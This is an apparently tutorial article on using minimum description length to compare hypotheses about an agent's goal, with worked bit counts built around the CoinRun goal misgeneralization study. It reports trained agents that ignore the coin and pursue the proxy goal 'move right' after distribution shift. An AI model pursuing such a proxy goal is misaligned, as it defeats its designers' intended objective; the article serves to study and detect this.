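# Comparing rival hypotheses about an agent's goal by minimum description length

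## Two goals that explain the same training behaviour

Minimum description length (MDL) is a statistical method for choosing between rival explanations of the same data. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019), a review of the field, states the core idea that the shortest description of the data provides the best explanation of them. The method is useful for studying artificial agents because an agent's behaviour in training often fits several goals that would lead to quite different behaviour elsewhere. If an analyst writes down each candidate goal as a hypothesis, MDL assigns each one a description length in bits, and the analyst prefers the hypothesis with the shortest.

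### The coin game

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) showed how this ambiguity arises in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on a modified version of CoinRun, an arcade-style game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts at the left of the level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin ends the episode and earns a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

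The agent has a *policy*, a rule, possibly random, for picking an action in each situation. Here the situation is the picture on the screen and the actions are the moves of the game. A *reward function* assigns a number to each thing that can happen, in this case 10 for touching the coin and 0 for everything else. Training adjusts the policy so that it earns more reward. The reward function is part of the training program, and training does not copy it into the agent. A policy that heads for the coin and one that heads right and ignores the coin both earn 10 on every training level they complete.

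"Reach the coin" is the *intended goal*, the one the reward was meant to teach. "Move right" is a *proxy goal*, another goal that earned the same reward in training. Either can be written as a reward function. The first rewards touching the coin, and the second might give one point for each step to the right. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to pick up proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal, perhaps because they depend on simpler features or give reward more often. They compare this with evolution, which optimised for genetic fitness and produced humans who care more about food and love than about the number of their descendants.

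The two goals lead to different behaviour after a *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations met in training and those met in testing. In the test levels, the coin lay at a random reachable spot, and the trained agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that the agent still plays competently but pursues something other than the intended goal. They relate it to a known difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, the task of working out a reward function from behaviour. The same behaviour can be optimal under two reward functions that require different behaviour in situations not yet observed.

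A goal alone does not predict actions. "Reach the coin" does not settle whether the agent jumps now or a moment later, or how often it blunders into an enemy. Predicting these also requires what Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call a *planner*, a function that maps a reward function to a policy and contains all the agent's rationality, irrationality and biases. They had humans in mind, but the definition also works for a game-playing agent. One planner always takes the best action for the goal, while another usually does so but otherwise presses a random button. Given a goal and a planner of the second kind, an analyst can assign a probability to every action in every situation, as the scoring requires.

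### From probabilities to bits

A bit is one binary digit. Suppose an agent has four possible moves. An analyst can label them 00, 01, 10 and 11, so each move takes 2 bits to record and a hundred moves take 200 bits.

If the agent moves right much more often than it does anything else, a code with codewords of unequal length does better:

| Move | Codeword | Length in bits | Matching probability |
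|---|---|---|---|
| right | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| up | 10 | 2 | 1/4 |
| left | 110 | 3 | 1/8 |
| down | 111 | 3 | 1/8 |

If the moves occur with the probabilities in the last column, the average falls to 1.75 bits per move, so a hundred moves take about 175 bits. This is a prefix code, which means that no codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader can split 0100 into right, up, right without separators.

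Short codewords are in limited supply. Once 0 stands for "right", every other codeword has to begin with 1. The Kraft inequality states that in any prefix code, the sum of 2^(−length) over all the codewords is at most 1. In the table the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1, which reaches this limit. Positive numbers that add up to at most 1 behave like probabilities, so every code implies a set of probabilities. Conversely, for any set of probabilities there is a code in which an outcome of probability p takes −log₂ p bits, rounded up. Grünwald calls this correspondence between codes and probabilities the most important observation in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*.

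An outcome of probability 1/2 therefore takes 1 bit to encode, and an outcome of probability 1/8 takes 3. If the hypothesis gave an outcome a probability of 0.9, encoding it takes about 0.15 of a bit; at a probability of 0.01, it takes about 6.6 bits. Because the probabilities of successive moves multiply, their code lengths add up. The length for a single move can be a fraction of a bit because rounding applies only once, to the code for the whole sequence of moves, and adds at most one bit in total.

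No code has a shorter average length than this one if the moves occur with the stated probabilities. Wrong probabilities waste bits, and over a long record the waste grows in proportion to the record's length. A codelength can therefore measure how well a hypothesis predicts.

Grünwald illustrates the link between regularity and compression with three strings of 10,000 binary digits. The first repeats 0001, so a one-line program can print it. The second comes from tosses of a fair coin, so almost certainly no description is much shorter than the string. The third contains about four times as many 0s as 1s, in no particular order. A code built for that ratio needs about 0.72 bits per digit, or roughly 7,200 bits.

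The analyst has to fix the code before looking at the data, because afterwards anyone can invent a code in which the single digit 1 stands for exactly the string that turned up. With a code fixed in advance, bits saved are evidence of a real pattern, because luck very rarely produces large savings. For example, the chance of compressing a string of fair coin tosses by more than 20 bits is below one in a million.

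Hypotheses have codelengths too. If an analyst writes them in a language where no complete sentence is the beginning of another, then by the Kraft inequality a hypothesis of length L bits corresponds to a *prior* probability of 2^(−L), assigned before any data come in. Each extra bit halves this probability, so a hypothesis that takes ten more bits to state starts out 1,024 times less probable. Wallace and Georgeff (1983) point out in *A General Objective for Inductive Inference* that choosing a language for hypotheses also means choosing a prior over them.

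### The two-part principle

The two kinds of length now go into one sum. Let D be the data and H a hypothesis about them. The two-part version of MDL selects the H that minimises

L(H) + L(D|H)

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis, and L(D|H) is the number of bits needed to state the data with its help, which by the rule above is −log₂ of the probability that H gives to D. When the hypothesis concerns an agent's goal, the first term is the *hypothesis cost*: the bits for the goal and, where it varies between hypotheses, the planner. The second is the *residual cost*, the bits for the agent's actions once the hypothesis is known. Their total is the *two-part score*, and lower is better.

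Grünwald points out that when one quantity is used to predict another, the description of the inputs has the same length under every hypothesis, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Here the inputs are the situations in which the agent acted, so "reach the coin" and "move right" can be compared without encoding the layout of the game levels.

Adding the two terms guards against two opposite kinds of bad explanation. Grünwald illustrates this with fitting a curve to scattered points. A polynomial of high enough degree passes through every point exactly, but it takes many coefficients to write down and usually predicts new points badly. A straight line takes only two coefficients but may miss the trend. For an agent, the equivalent of the overfitted curve is a hypothesis that lists every action the agent took in every level. Its residual term is zero, but its hypothesis term is the length of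 the whole list. The opposite extreme is the hypothesis "the agent presses buttons at random", which is very short but leaves every move to be encoded in full.

Wallace and Georgeff compared descriptions of a set of points in a square, some lying along lines and some of them noise. A plain list of the coordinates took 317.7 bits. The best description using one line took 294.9 bits, including the bits needed to state the line, and the best using two lines took 298.7. The second line saved fewer bits by improving the fit than it took to state, so they preferred one line. On another set of points, the best two-line description took 309.0 bits and the best one-line description took 320.8, which was more than the plain list. By their definition, an explanation has to be shorter than the data, so the one-line theory did not explain these points. The same test is sensible for goals. A hypothesis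 about what an agent pursues explains nothing if stating it and using it to describe the agent's moves takes more bits than listing the moves.

Jorma Rissanen named the principle and did most of the work to develop it. In *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, Rissanen (1978) started from the number of digits needed to write down an observed time series under an assumed model. Minimising that number yields both the model's structure and its parameter values. In a related earlier paper, *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) assigned prior probabilities to sequences according to the length of the inputs that make a universal computer print them. According to Grünwald, Rissanen did not know Solomonoff's work at the time and drew on a related 1965 paper by Andrei Kolmogorov.

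The other related idea is the minimum message length principle. In *An information measure for classification*, Wallace and Boulton (1968) proposed that the best way to sort things into natural classes is the one that gives the shortest record of all the measurements. The message first describes the classes and then encodes the measurements. They saw that the first part is needed because the second keeps getting shorter as classes are added, so its length alone can't determine how many classes there are. They also observed that the length of the first part plays the role of minus the logarithm of a prior probability.

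That remark connects the principle with Bayesian inference, which ranks hypotheses by their *posterior* probability, their probability once the data are in. Vitányi and Li (2008), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, derive the two-part sum in a few lines. Bayes's rule reads

Pr(H|D) = Pr(D|H) · P(H) / Pr(D)

and taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

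−log Pr(H|D) = −log Pr(D|H) − log P(H) + log Pr(D).

The last term is the same for every hypothesis, so it drops out of the comparison. If P(H) is 2^(−L(H)), the remaining terms sum to L(D|H) + L(H). The most probable hypothesis therefore has the shortest total description, and a difference of n bits between two totals corresponds to odds of 2^n to 1. For example, the 3.8-bit difference between Wallace and Georgeff's one-line and two-line theories gives odds of about 14 to 1.

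Vitányi and Li show that an ideal version of MDL, which uses the shortest descriptions any program could achieve, matches Bayesian reasoning when the data look random relative to the hypothesis. An agent whose mistakes follow a pattern breaks that condition, because a shorter description could use the pattern, while −log₂ p adds bits for every mistake separately.

Researchers also disagree about what the prior means. Wallace and his co-workers regarded their method as fully Bayesian, with codelengths expressing an investigator's expectations. Rissanen rejected the assumption that any hypothesis on the list is the true one and treated codelengths purely as tools for finding regularities. Grünwald defends the preference for short hypotheses as a good strategy when data are few, and denies that it amounts to a belief that the world is simple. The difference rarely matters in practice for polynomials,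 but it matters more for goals, because someone who asks whether an agent is after the coin usually wants to know a fact about that agent. On Grünwald's reading, the brevity of "move right" is a reason to try that hypothesis first, but we need a further argument to show that training tends to produce agents with short goals.

Rissanen and others later moved from two-part codes to codes for whole families of hypotheses, which avoid the awkward choice of how to encode each hypothesis. Two-part codes still work well for comparing goals because they select one hypothesis. Grünwald notes a similar need in biology, where a researcher reconstructing an evolutionary tree wants one tree, and a weighted mixture of several is almost impossible to interpret.

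### What the score ranks

The two-part score ranks only the hypotheses that somebody has written down, for one agent and one record of its behaviour. Langosco and colleagues mention a third possibility for the coin game, that the agent heads for the tall wall beside which the coin always lay. An analyst who scored only "reach the coin" and "move right" would learn which of them ranked higher, but not that the wall was also a possible goal.

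The score also does not measure how complex the agent's neural network is. The hypothesis's description length is the number of bits used to describe a goal, and the score does not include the network's weights. If two networks of very different sizes made the same moves on the same levels, each goal hypothesis would get the same score for both. A goal's description may also be short in the analyst's language even if the goal is hard for a particular network to learn, or long even if the goal is easy to learn.

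Ranking hypotheses differs from forecasting, as Vitányi and Li show with a probability example that also applies to the game. Suppose the evidence gives "move right" a probability of 2/3 and "reach the coin" a probability of 1/3, and the agent is in a level where the coin is behind it. Under the more probable hypothesis, the agent keeps moving right. But the better forecast weighs both hypotheses and gives a 1/3 chance that the agent turns back, assuming the planner makes no mistakes. Someone deciding whether to deploy the agent should keep both probabilities.

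More data usually settle such questions, provided the hypotheses assign different probabilities to those data. Grünwald reports that for a wide range of models, the two-part method eventually selects the hypothesis that generated the data, whatever code the analyst fixes for the hypotheses. But as long as "reach the coin" and "move right" assign the same probabilities to the agent's moves on every training level, each new training episode adds the same number of bits to both totals. However many episodes there are, the gap between the totals remains the difference in length between the two goal descriptions, which depends on the language the analyst wrote them in.

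## Computing the score, with a worked example

Only situations in which two goals predict different actions can change the gap between their totals, so an informative record has to include some. Scoring a record takes five steps:

1. Write a candidate goal in the hypothesis language and count its length in bits.
2. Plan for that goal, that is, work out which action or actions would serve it best in each recorded situation.
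3. Mark each action the agent took as best or not best for the goal.
4. Count the bits needed to state the marks, and any further bits needed to state the actions themselves.
5. Add the results of steps 1 and 4, then do the same for the next goal.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses standard reinforcement learning for the second step. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the value of what follows, with later rewards counting for less. In the paper's test world, a grid with coloured balloons, a goal gives a reward of 1 for reaching one particular balloon and 0 for anything else. The best moves from any cell are therefore the ones that begin a shortest route to that balloon.

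An "error" in the third step is any action that is not best for the hypothesised goal, even if the agent did not make a mistake. For example, an agent that purposefully runs past the coin makes an error at every step under "reach the coin" and none under "move right".

*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan et al., 2025) describes a two-part code as a message from Alice to Bob, who both already have the inputs. If they have also agreed on a planner, Alice only has to send the goal and the agent's departures from the plan, because Bob can work out the plan himself.

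### The cost of the errors

Suppose the agent made T choices, of which k were errors. The simplest planner that allows errors takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, independently at each choice. The probability of any particular pattern of k errors is then (1 − ε)^(T−k) · ε^k.

The analyst doesn't know the error rate ε. Orseau and colleagues therefore average this probability over all rates from 0 to 1, with equal weight on each:

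∫₀¹ (1 − ε)^(T−k) · ε^k dε = k!(T − k)! / (T + 1)! = 1 / [(T + 1) · C(T,k)]

Here C(T,k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of T. Taking minus the base-2 logarithm gives the cost of the marks in bits:

log₂(T + 1) + log₂ C(T,k)

The two terms can also be read as a two-part message from Alice to Bob. Alice first sends the number of errors, k, which is one of T + 1 possible values from 0 to T. This leaves C(T,k) possible error patterns, and she then sends the position of the right one in an agreed list. *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* encodes a subset of a larger set in the same way, by its index among all subsets of that size.

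If the agent has only two possible actions and one of them is best, the marks already determine the actions. With more actions, Alice must also specify which of the best or non-best actions the agent took. For a best choice, the number of bits this takes is the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions that tie for best. For an error, it is the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions that are not best. Suppose an agent can move in four directions toward a coin above it and to its right. "Up" and "right" may be equally good, and specifying which it took requires 1 bit. Where only one direction is best, an error leaves three possibilities and requires about 1.58 bits. These extra bits prevent a vague goal from scoring well just because the agent rarely violates it. For example, an agent can never violate a goal under which every action is equally good, but Alice then has to specify every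 action in full.

Two details matter when comparing these numbers with published ones. The standard version of this planner, ε-greedy, can pick the best action when it acts randomly, but Orseau and colleagues exclude that case so that the integral has a simple form. They also report scores in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Averaging over ε makes this a two-part code for the goal only. A fully two-part code would also state a value of ε. That value needn't be precise, because the observed share of errors fluctuates by roughly 1/√T, so only about √T values are worth telling apart. Picking one takes about ½ log₂ T bits, which agrees with the general rule in *Minimum Description Length Revisited* of half a logarithm per adjustable parameter, plus a constant. For 120 choices that is about 3.5 bits, whereas the averaged code uses log₂(T + 1), or 6.9 bits,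 to state the number of errors. It recovers most of the difference because knowing the exact number leaves fewer patterns of errors to choose from. With 7 errors in 120 choices, the averaged code takes 42.7 bits and the fully two-part code takes 41.9, leaving out the constant.

### A worked example

Suppose the agent in a simplified coin game repeatedly chooses between left and right. The two candidate goals are "move right", which is 6 bits long in some language fixed beforehand, and "reach the coin", which is 10 bits long. The record has 120 choices. The first 100 come from training levels, where the coin is to the right, so both goals predict "right". The agent goes right in 95 of them. The other 20 come from shifted levels, where the coin is to the left, so the goals predict different choices. The agent goes right in 18 of these.

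Both goals have 5 errors on the training choices. C(100,5) is 75,287,520, whose base-2 logarithm is 26.2, and log₂ 101 is 6.7, so the residuals take 32.8 bits to encode under either goal. The totals are 38.8 bits for "move right" and 42.8 bits for "reach the coin". The 4-bit gap comes entirely from the difference in the hypotheses' description lengths.

Over all 120 choices, "move right" has 7 errors, the original 5 plus the 2 shifted choices in which the agent went for the coin. "Reach the coin" has 23, the original 5 plus the other 18 shifted choices. The residuals now take 42.7 and 88.1 bits, bringing the totals to 48.7 and 98.1 bits. The 20 shifted choices added 9.9 bits to the first total and 55.2 to the second, although a plain list of 20 two-way choices takes only 20 bits. The code for "reach the coin" uses more bits than the plain list because the 100 training choices had indicated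 an error rate of about 5 per cent, and the agent then went against the goal nine times out of ten.

Even so, 98.1 bits is less than the 120 bits needed for a plain list of the whole record. By Wallace and Georgeff's test, "reach the coin" still explains the data, because its successes in training outweigh its failures afterwards. Beating the plain list is therefore weak evidence for a goal if most of the record comes from training.

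### When a longer goal pays for itself

The two exceptions may not be accidents. Suppose the coin was within two cells of the agent both times, and farther away in the other 18 shifted choices. That suggests a third hypothesis, "go to the coin if it is within two cells, otherwise right". Stating the condition takes extra bits, so assume the whole hypothesis takes 22 bits.

This goal also predicts "right" at every training choice, and it accounts for both exceptions, so its only errors are the 5 in training. Encoding the actions given this goal takes 34.4 bits, which brings the total to 56.4. Compared with "move right", it needs 8.3 fewer bits for the actions but 16 more to state the goal, so its total is 7.7 bits higher.

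Now double every count, so that the record has 200 training choices with 10 errors and 40 shifted choices with 4 moves to a nearby coin:

| Hypothesis | Hypothesis cost | Total, 100 choices | Total, 120 choices | Total, 240 choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| move right | 6 | 38.8 | 48.7 | 87.7 |
| reach the coin | 10 | 42.8 | 98.1 | 183.2 |
| coin if within two cells, otherwise right | 22 | 54.8 | 56.4 | 86.9 |

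The total description using the conditional goal is now about 0.8 bits shorter than its rival. Stating the conditional goal takes 16 extra bits, counted once, but it saves about 0.07 bits on each choice, so the saving exceeds the extra length after roughly 230 choices. A short record therefore favours simple goals even when the agent's real goal is complicated.

The conditional goal keeps saving bits only if the pattern continues. If the two exceptions were chance slips, later slips would happen at any distance from the coin, and the agent would sometimes run past a coin right beside it. The conditional goal would then make errors too, and it would never save enough bits to offset its longer description.

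An analyst may well have thought of the condition only after seeing the exceptions. That is legitimate if the language was fixed beforehand, because the 22 bits counted for the condition already account for the search among about four million strings of that length.

The agent may also have changed its goal. Orseau and colleagues allow for this with a code in which the goal can switch during the record. A switch at step t adds about log(t + 1) plus the logarithm of the number of candidate goals to the description length. With two candidates and a switch around step 110, that is nearly 8 bits. Explaining an isolated move toward the coin this way would take two switches, one there and one back, and add almost 16 bits, while treating the move as an error adds about 4. Switching therefore shortens the description only when the agent pursues the second goal for a longer stretch.

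Andrew Barron and Thomas Cover gave the trade-off between fit and length a general form in 1991. They called it the index of resolvability, and *From ε-entropy to KL-entropy* writes it as the smallest value, over all hypotheses, of

D + (λ/n) · ln(1/π)

where n is the number of observations, π is the hypothesis's prior probability and D is its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, the average codelength per observation that it wastes. With λ = 1, the second term is the hypothesis cost spread over the data. As n grows that term shrinks, and a longer hypothesis with a smaller D takes over. Setting λ above 1 charges more for length and makes the choice more stable. At λ = 2, the conditional goal would need about 450 choices to overtake "move right".

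The index also limits how far the selected hypothesis is likely to be from the truth. *Improved MDL Estimators Using Fiber Bundle of Local Exponential Families* (2023) summarises Barron and Cover's theorem, which others extended: if a two-part code uses only a few more bits than a code built from the true probabilities, the hypothesis it selects has a small expected error.

### The best goal or a weighted mixture

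A Bayesian mixture forecasts by weighting each goal's prediction by that goal's posterior probability. Duersch and Catanach (2021) argue for such mixtures in *Parsimonious Inference*, especially when data are scarce and the posterior depends mostly on the prior.

On the doubled record, the mixture's forecast can differ substantially from that of the best goal alone. The conditional goal leads "move right" by only 0.8 bits, which gives it odds of 1.7 to 1, or 63 per cent of the weight against 37. If the coin is two cells to the left, the conditional goal alone predicts a left turn with a probability of about 95 per cent, allowing for its error rate. The mixture gives a left turn a probability of only about 63 per cent, because it also includes the forecast from "move right". On the original 120 choices, the mixture and the best goal give almost the same forecast, because "move right" leads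 by 7.7 bits and has over 99 per cent of the weight.

In *Strong Asymptotic Assertions for Discrete MDL in Regression and Classification* (2005), Jan Poland and Marcus Hutter bound the prediction error that can result from choosing a single hypothesis. They study a task of the same form as this one, predicting an output from a finite set when the input is known. They assume that one hypothesis on the list, with prior weight w, gives the true probabilities. Before each observation, the method predicts with whichever hypothesis currently has the shortest total description length. The squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities, summed over all outputs and all time, have an expected total of at most 21/w.

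Because the sum is finite, the predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability one, but the limit on the sum can be very large. *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction* (Poland and Hutter, 2004) gives Solomonoff's corresponding limit for Bayesian mixtures as ln(1/w). For a hypothesis of 6 bits, w = 1/64, so the two-part limit is 1,344 and the mixture limit is 4.2. At 22 bits they are about 88 million and 15. (Strictly, the bits should also cover the error rate, which makes the two-part limit larger still.) The squared error at a single choice can't exceed 2, so the total over 120 choices can't exceed 240. Both two-part limits are above that, so they guarantee nothing about a record of that length.

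The difference is real, not just a weakness of the proof, as an example from Poland and Hutter shows when applied to an agent. The agent always goes right. One hypothesis predicts exactly that, and 999 others, equally long, each predict that it will go right up to some particular step and left forever after. At each of the first 999 steps, one false hypothesis that still fits the data predicts left. A version of MDL that finds the shortest description for each possible next move therefore finds two of equal length and gives each move a probability of 1/2. Its total squared error is about 500, while the mixture's is at most 6.9, because the mixture takes into account how many hypotheses predict that the agent will keep going right.

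The error bounds are better for short lists of hypotheses, at least in simple cases. Poland and Hutter (2006), in *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences*, study tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. With N hypotheses on the list, the total squared error is at most a constant times N plus the length of the true hypothesis in bits. The expected error at the n-th toss is at most about that length divided by n, by an argument they trace to Barron and Cover. These bounds would be reassuring for a list of three goals, but an agent's actions depend on its situation, while the coin tosses have no inputs. Poland and Hutter say it is not obvious whether their proofs extend to predictions that depend on inputs, so the small bound may not hold for goals.

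All of Poland and Hutter's bounds assume that the true hypothesis is on the list. Poland and Hutter cite work showing that both MDL and Bayesian mixtures can fail very badly when it isn't, and *Minimum Description Length Revisited* gives a similar warning. The true hypothesis is probably missing in most cases, since it would be surprising if a trained network behaved exactly like an independent-error planner for a one-line goal. The scores can still rank the goals on the existing record, but the theorems don't guarantee that more data will lead to good predictions.

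### Reading a gap of 3 bits and a gap of 50

A gap of 3 bits means odds of 8 to 1, which is weak evidence. In the example, the choice of language alone produced a gap of 4 bits before the two goals had predicted different choices. One more observation can also cancel a gap of this size. After the 100 training choices, the first shifted choice is worth exactly 4 bits, so the goals would have tied if the agent had turned back for the coin. With a gap of 3 bits, it is sensible to keep both goals and look for more situations that distinguish them.

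A gap of 50 bits corresponds to odds of about 10^15 to 1. The final gap between "move right" and "reach the coin" is 49.4 bits, of which 4 come from the language and 45.4 from the agent's behaviour. The result would reverse only in a language where "move right" was about 45 bits longer than "reach the coin", which is hard to imagine for two such short goals.

Nobody should take the odds literally, because the chance that the planner is wrong, or that the agent pursues a goal missing from the list, is far greater than one in 10^15. Under the stated assumptions, a gap this large settles the comparison between the two goals, so any remaining doubt is about the assumptions.

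### Steps within an episode

The assumption most likely to inflate a gap is that errors occur independently. If the 240 choices in the doubled record were really the original 120, each logged twice from neighbouring frames of the game, the record would contain no new behaviour, but the formula would give the same totals as for 240 separate choices. The conditional goal would still overtake "move right", and the gap between "move right" and "reach the coin" would still grow from 49 bits to 95.

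Real records have the same problem, though usually to a lesser degree. Neighbouring frames look alike, and a network usually responds to similar pictures with similar actions. An agent that has started to run right will probably still be running right a moment later, whatever its goal. This is a problem when an error at one step makes an error at the next more likely, even when the situation is known. The resemblance between situations is harmless in itself, since Poland and Hutter allow any mechanism to produce the inputs.

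The analyst can also use a different code for the errors. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* mentions comparing a model of independent tosses with a first-order Markov model, in which each outcome depends on the one before. For an agent, the Markov model has two error rates, one for steps that follow a best action and one for steps that follow an error. The analyst can apply the same formula to each group of steps and add the results.

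Suppose the 120 choices form one continuous run, with the 5 training errors in a row, then later 18 moves to the right in a row, then the 2 moves to the coin. Under "reach the coin", 97 steps follow a best action (counting the first step) and include 2 errors, while 23 steps follow an error and include 21 errors. The residual length falls from 88.1 bits to 31.4. Under "move right", it falls from 42.7 bits to 24.9. Adding the length of each hypothesis gives totals of 41.4 bits for "reach the coin" and 30.9 for "move right".

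The gap has shrunk from 49.4 bits to 10.5, or odds of about 1,400 to 1, although the error counts are the same. "Move right" still scores better, but 18 steps to the right now count for little more than a single decision to go that way. If the 18 moves had come from 18 separate levels, each with a fresh start, the larger figure would be much easier to defend. An analyst should report the number of episodes along with the number of steps. As a cautious check, the analyst can keep only the first choice in each episode on which the goals disagree and see whether the ranking stays the same.

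## How the hypothesis language sets the price of a goal

The lengths in the worked example, 6 bits for "move right" and 10 for "reach the coin", were assumed. A goal's description length depends on the hypothesis language, the vocabulary and grammar in which the analyst writes goals. Mentioning something takes few bits if the language has a word for it. Otherwise, the analyst has to define it using other words, which adds to the hypothesis's description length.

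### Two grammars for the coin game

In the simplified game, where the agent only chooses between left and right, an *object language* might have names for eight kinds of object, including the coin, the agent and the wall at the left-hand end of the level. Each sentence starts with one bit that selects one of two forms. The first is "reach X", where naming the object X takes 3 bits. The second is "increase (or decrease) the distance between X and Y", where the direction takes 1 bit and each object takes 3 bits. "Reach the coin" then takes 1 + 3 = 4 bits. The language has no word for "right", so the analyst has to write "increase the distance between the agent and the left-hand wall", which takes 1 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 8 bits.

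A *screen language* might have terms for directions and colours but none for objects. The first bit selects either "move in direction D" or "touch pattern P". Choosing one of four directions takes 2 more bits, so "move right" takes 3 bits. A pattern is a square of 4 by 4 pixels, each in one of eight colours. "Reach the coin" has to be written as a pattern that draws the coin pixel by pixel, which takes 16 × 3 = 48 bits, or 49 with the first bit.

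| | Object language: reach the coin | Object language: move right | Screen language: reach the coin | Screen language: move right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis cost | 4 | 8 | 49 | 3 |
| Total, 100 training choices | 36.8 | 40.8 | 81.8 | 35.8 |
| Total, 120 choices, 18 of 20 shifted moves to the right | 92.1 | 50.7 | 137.1 | 45.7 |
| Total, 120 choices, 18 of 20 shifted moves to the coin | 46.7 | 96.1 | 91.7 | 91.1 |

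On the training choices alone, "reach the coin" leads by 4 bits in the object language, and "move right" leads by 46 bits in the screen language. As before, these leads come only from the wording of the goals. Adding the 20 shifted choices puts "move right" ahead in both languages.

The last row is for a different agent, which turned back for the coin in 18 of the 20 shifted choices. In the object language, "reach the coin" leads by 49.4 bits. In the screen language, "move right" still leads by 0.6 bits, because drawing the coin takes slightly more bits than "reach the coin" saves in describing the agent's moves. One more move toward the coin would shift the comparison by about 2.2 bits and reverse the order.

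Both languages are reasonable. A programmer who knows that the game's code contains a coin object would probably choose the first, and someone who has only seen the screen might choose the second.

### The invariance theorem

If the screen language also allowed definitions, the analyst could start with a preamble that draws all eight objects, at 48 bits each, and then write goals in object words. The preamble would take 384 bits, plus some more to define "reach" and "distance". A goal's shortest description in the screen language would therefore be at most a fixed number of bits longer than in the object language, however complicated the goal is.

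The invariance theorem makes the same claim for any two universal languages, meaning languages in which one can write any computation. For languages A and B there is a constant c such that, for every hypothesis H,

L_A(H) ≤ L_B(H) + c

where L is the length of the shortest description, and c is the length of a program in A that interprets B. Another constant covers translation from A to B, and the gap between two goals can change by as much as the sum of the two constants. Shaw and colleagues use the theorem to prove that there are *universal two-part codes*. The shortest total under such a code is at most a constant longer than under any other two-part code, whatever the data.

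The constants stay fixed while evidence accumulates, so they eventually stop mattering. In the example, the 20 shifted choices separated the goals by 45.4 bits, or about 2.3 bits each. At that rate, it takes about 170 shifted choices to outweigh a preamble of 384 bits. Many records contain fewer choices than that, and an interpreter for a real programming language is much longer than 384 bits. Shaw and colleagues list this among the limitations of their result, since the constant becomes negligible only as the data grow more complex, and real datasets are finite.

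Orseau and colleagues point out that under a Solomonoff prior, the bias from the choice of prior vanishes quickly as the trajectory gets longer. This holds for predictions, but not for the gap between goals that predict the same actions.

### Lists, weights and sparse rewards

The simplest hypothesis language is a numbered list. Orseau and colleagues give each of the four balloons in their grid a weight of 1/4, so every goal takes 2 bits, however simple or complex it is, and only the residual code lengths affect the ranking.

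The same can happen with a much richer language. In *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) asked people to invent goals for a game in which the player launches a ball at a chosen power and angle. They translated the goals into programs and proposed a way to infer from a player's recorded shots which of several goals the player was pursuing. The 354 programs they used for this differ in length, but the method sets no prior over goals, which amounts to giving every candidate the same code length.

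A list is still a choice of language, because a goal that isn't on it effectively has infinite description length. A list of cells also works for only one map. In a game with many levels, "reach the coin" would become "reach cell 37 in level 1, cell 52 in level 2" and so on. With 64 cells per level, that takes 6 bits per level, or 600 bits for a hundred levels. By contrast, *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, a 2019 paper on inferring tasks from behaviour, treats a task as an abstract specification that picks out a different set of action sequences when the world changes. To predict behaviour after a distribution shift, a goal hypothesis needs abstract terms such as "coin" or "right".

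An analyst can make description length count by giving each goal a weight of 2^(−λℓ), where ℓ is the goal's description length and λ is a constant. This adds λℓ bits to the goal's score. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, mention this option when they compare their method with that of Orseau and colleagues. Setting λ = 1 gives the ordinary two-part score, and λ = 0 gives all goals equal weight. Orseau and colleagues suggest λ = 2 for one comparison between goals and reactive rules, because a goal's description length doesn't include the planning procedure.

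Changing λ scales the gap between two hypotheses' description lengths, but it doesn't change which goal has the shorter description. For the agent that turned back for the coin, setting λ = 1/2 in the screen language halves the 46-bit gap, and "reach the coin" then leads by 22.4 bits.

In their experiments, Xu and Rivera measure simplicity by *sparsity* instead. They count a reward function as simple if it is close to zero almost everywhere, because it then takes only a few numbers to specify. In a corridor of 20 cells, "reach the coin" rewards arrival at one cell, while "move right", written as one point per step, rewards 19 steps. "Move right" therefore counts as the more complicated goal. But a single reward at the right-hand end would lead to the same moves and is as sparse as a reward at the coin.

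### Different rewards, same behaviour

Many reward functions that look different have the same best actions. Xu and Rivera note that rescaling a reward function leaves its optimal policies unchanged, so the reward of 10 for touching the coin could be written as 1, which takes fewer bits.

An analyst can also add rewards that cancel out. Let Φ be a function that assigns a number to each situation and is zero wherever an episode ends, and let γ be the discount factor, by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. For each step from situation s to situation s′, add

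γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. Over an episode, the discounted additions are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. The positive term from each step cancels the negative term from the next, which leaves only −Φ(s₀). The agent can't change where it started, so its best actions stay the same. A reward function with a bonus for every approach to the coin and a penalty for every retreat can therefore make the same predictions as "reach the coin" while taking many more bits to state.

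Some changes that look equally harmless do affect behaviour. Adding one point to every step of the coin game would reward an agent for avoiding the coin, because touching it ends the episode.

If the planner depends only on which actions are best, all the reward functions in such a class give the same residual code length. The fair description length for the class is that of its shortest member. Minimising the two-part score selects that member, provided somebody has written it down. In a universal language, no procedure can find the shortest description in every case, so in practice the description length assigned to a goal is an upper bound. An analyst should put equal effort into shortening each rival, or a clumsy wording could decide the comparison.

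A Bayesian can instead add up the weights of all the members. Eight equivalent descriptions of 10 bits each have the same combined weight as one description of 7 bits. Xu and Rivera's measure is closer to this approach. It depends on the probability of getting a policy by sampling a reward function at random and then sampling a near-optimal policy for it, so a policy that is optimal for many reward functions scores well.

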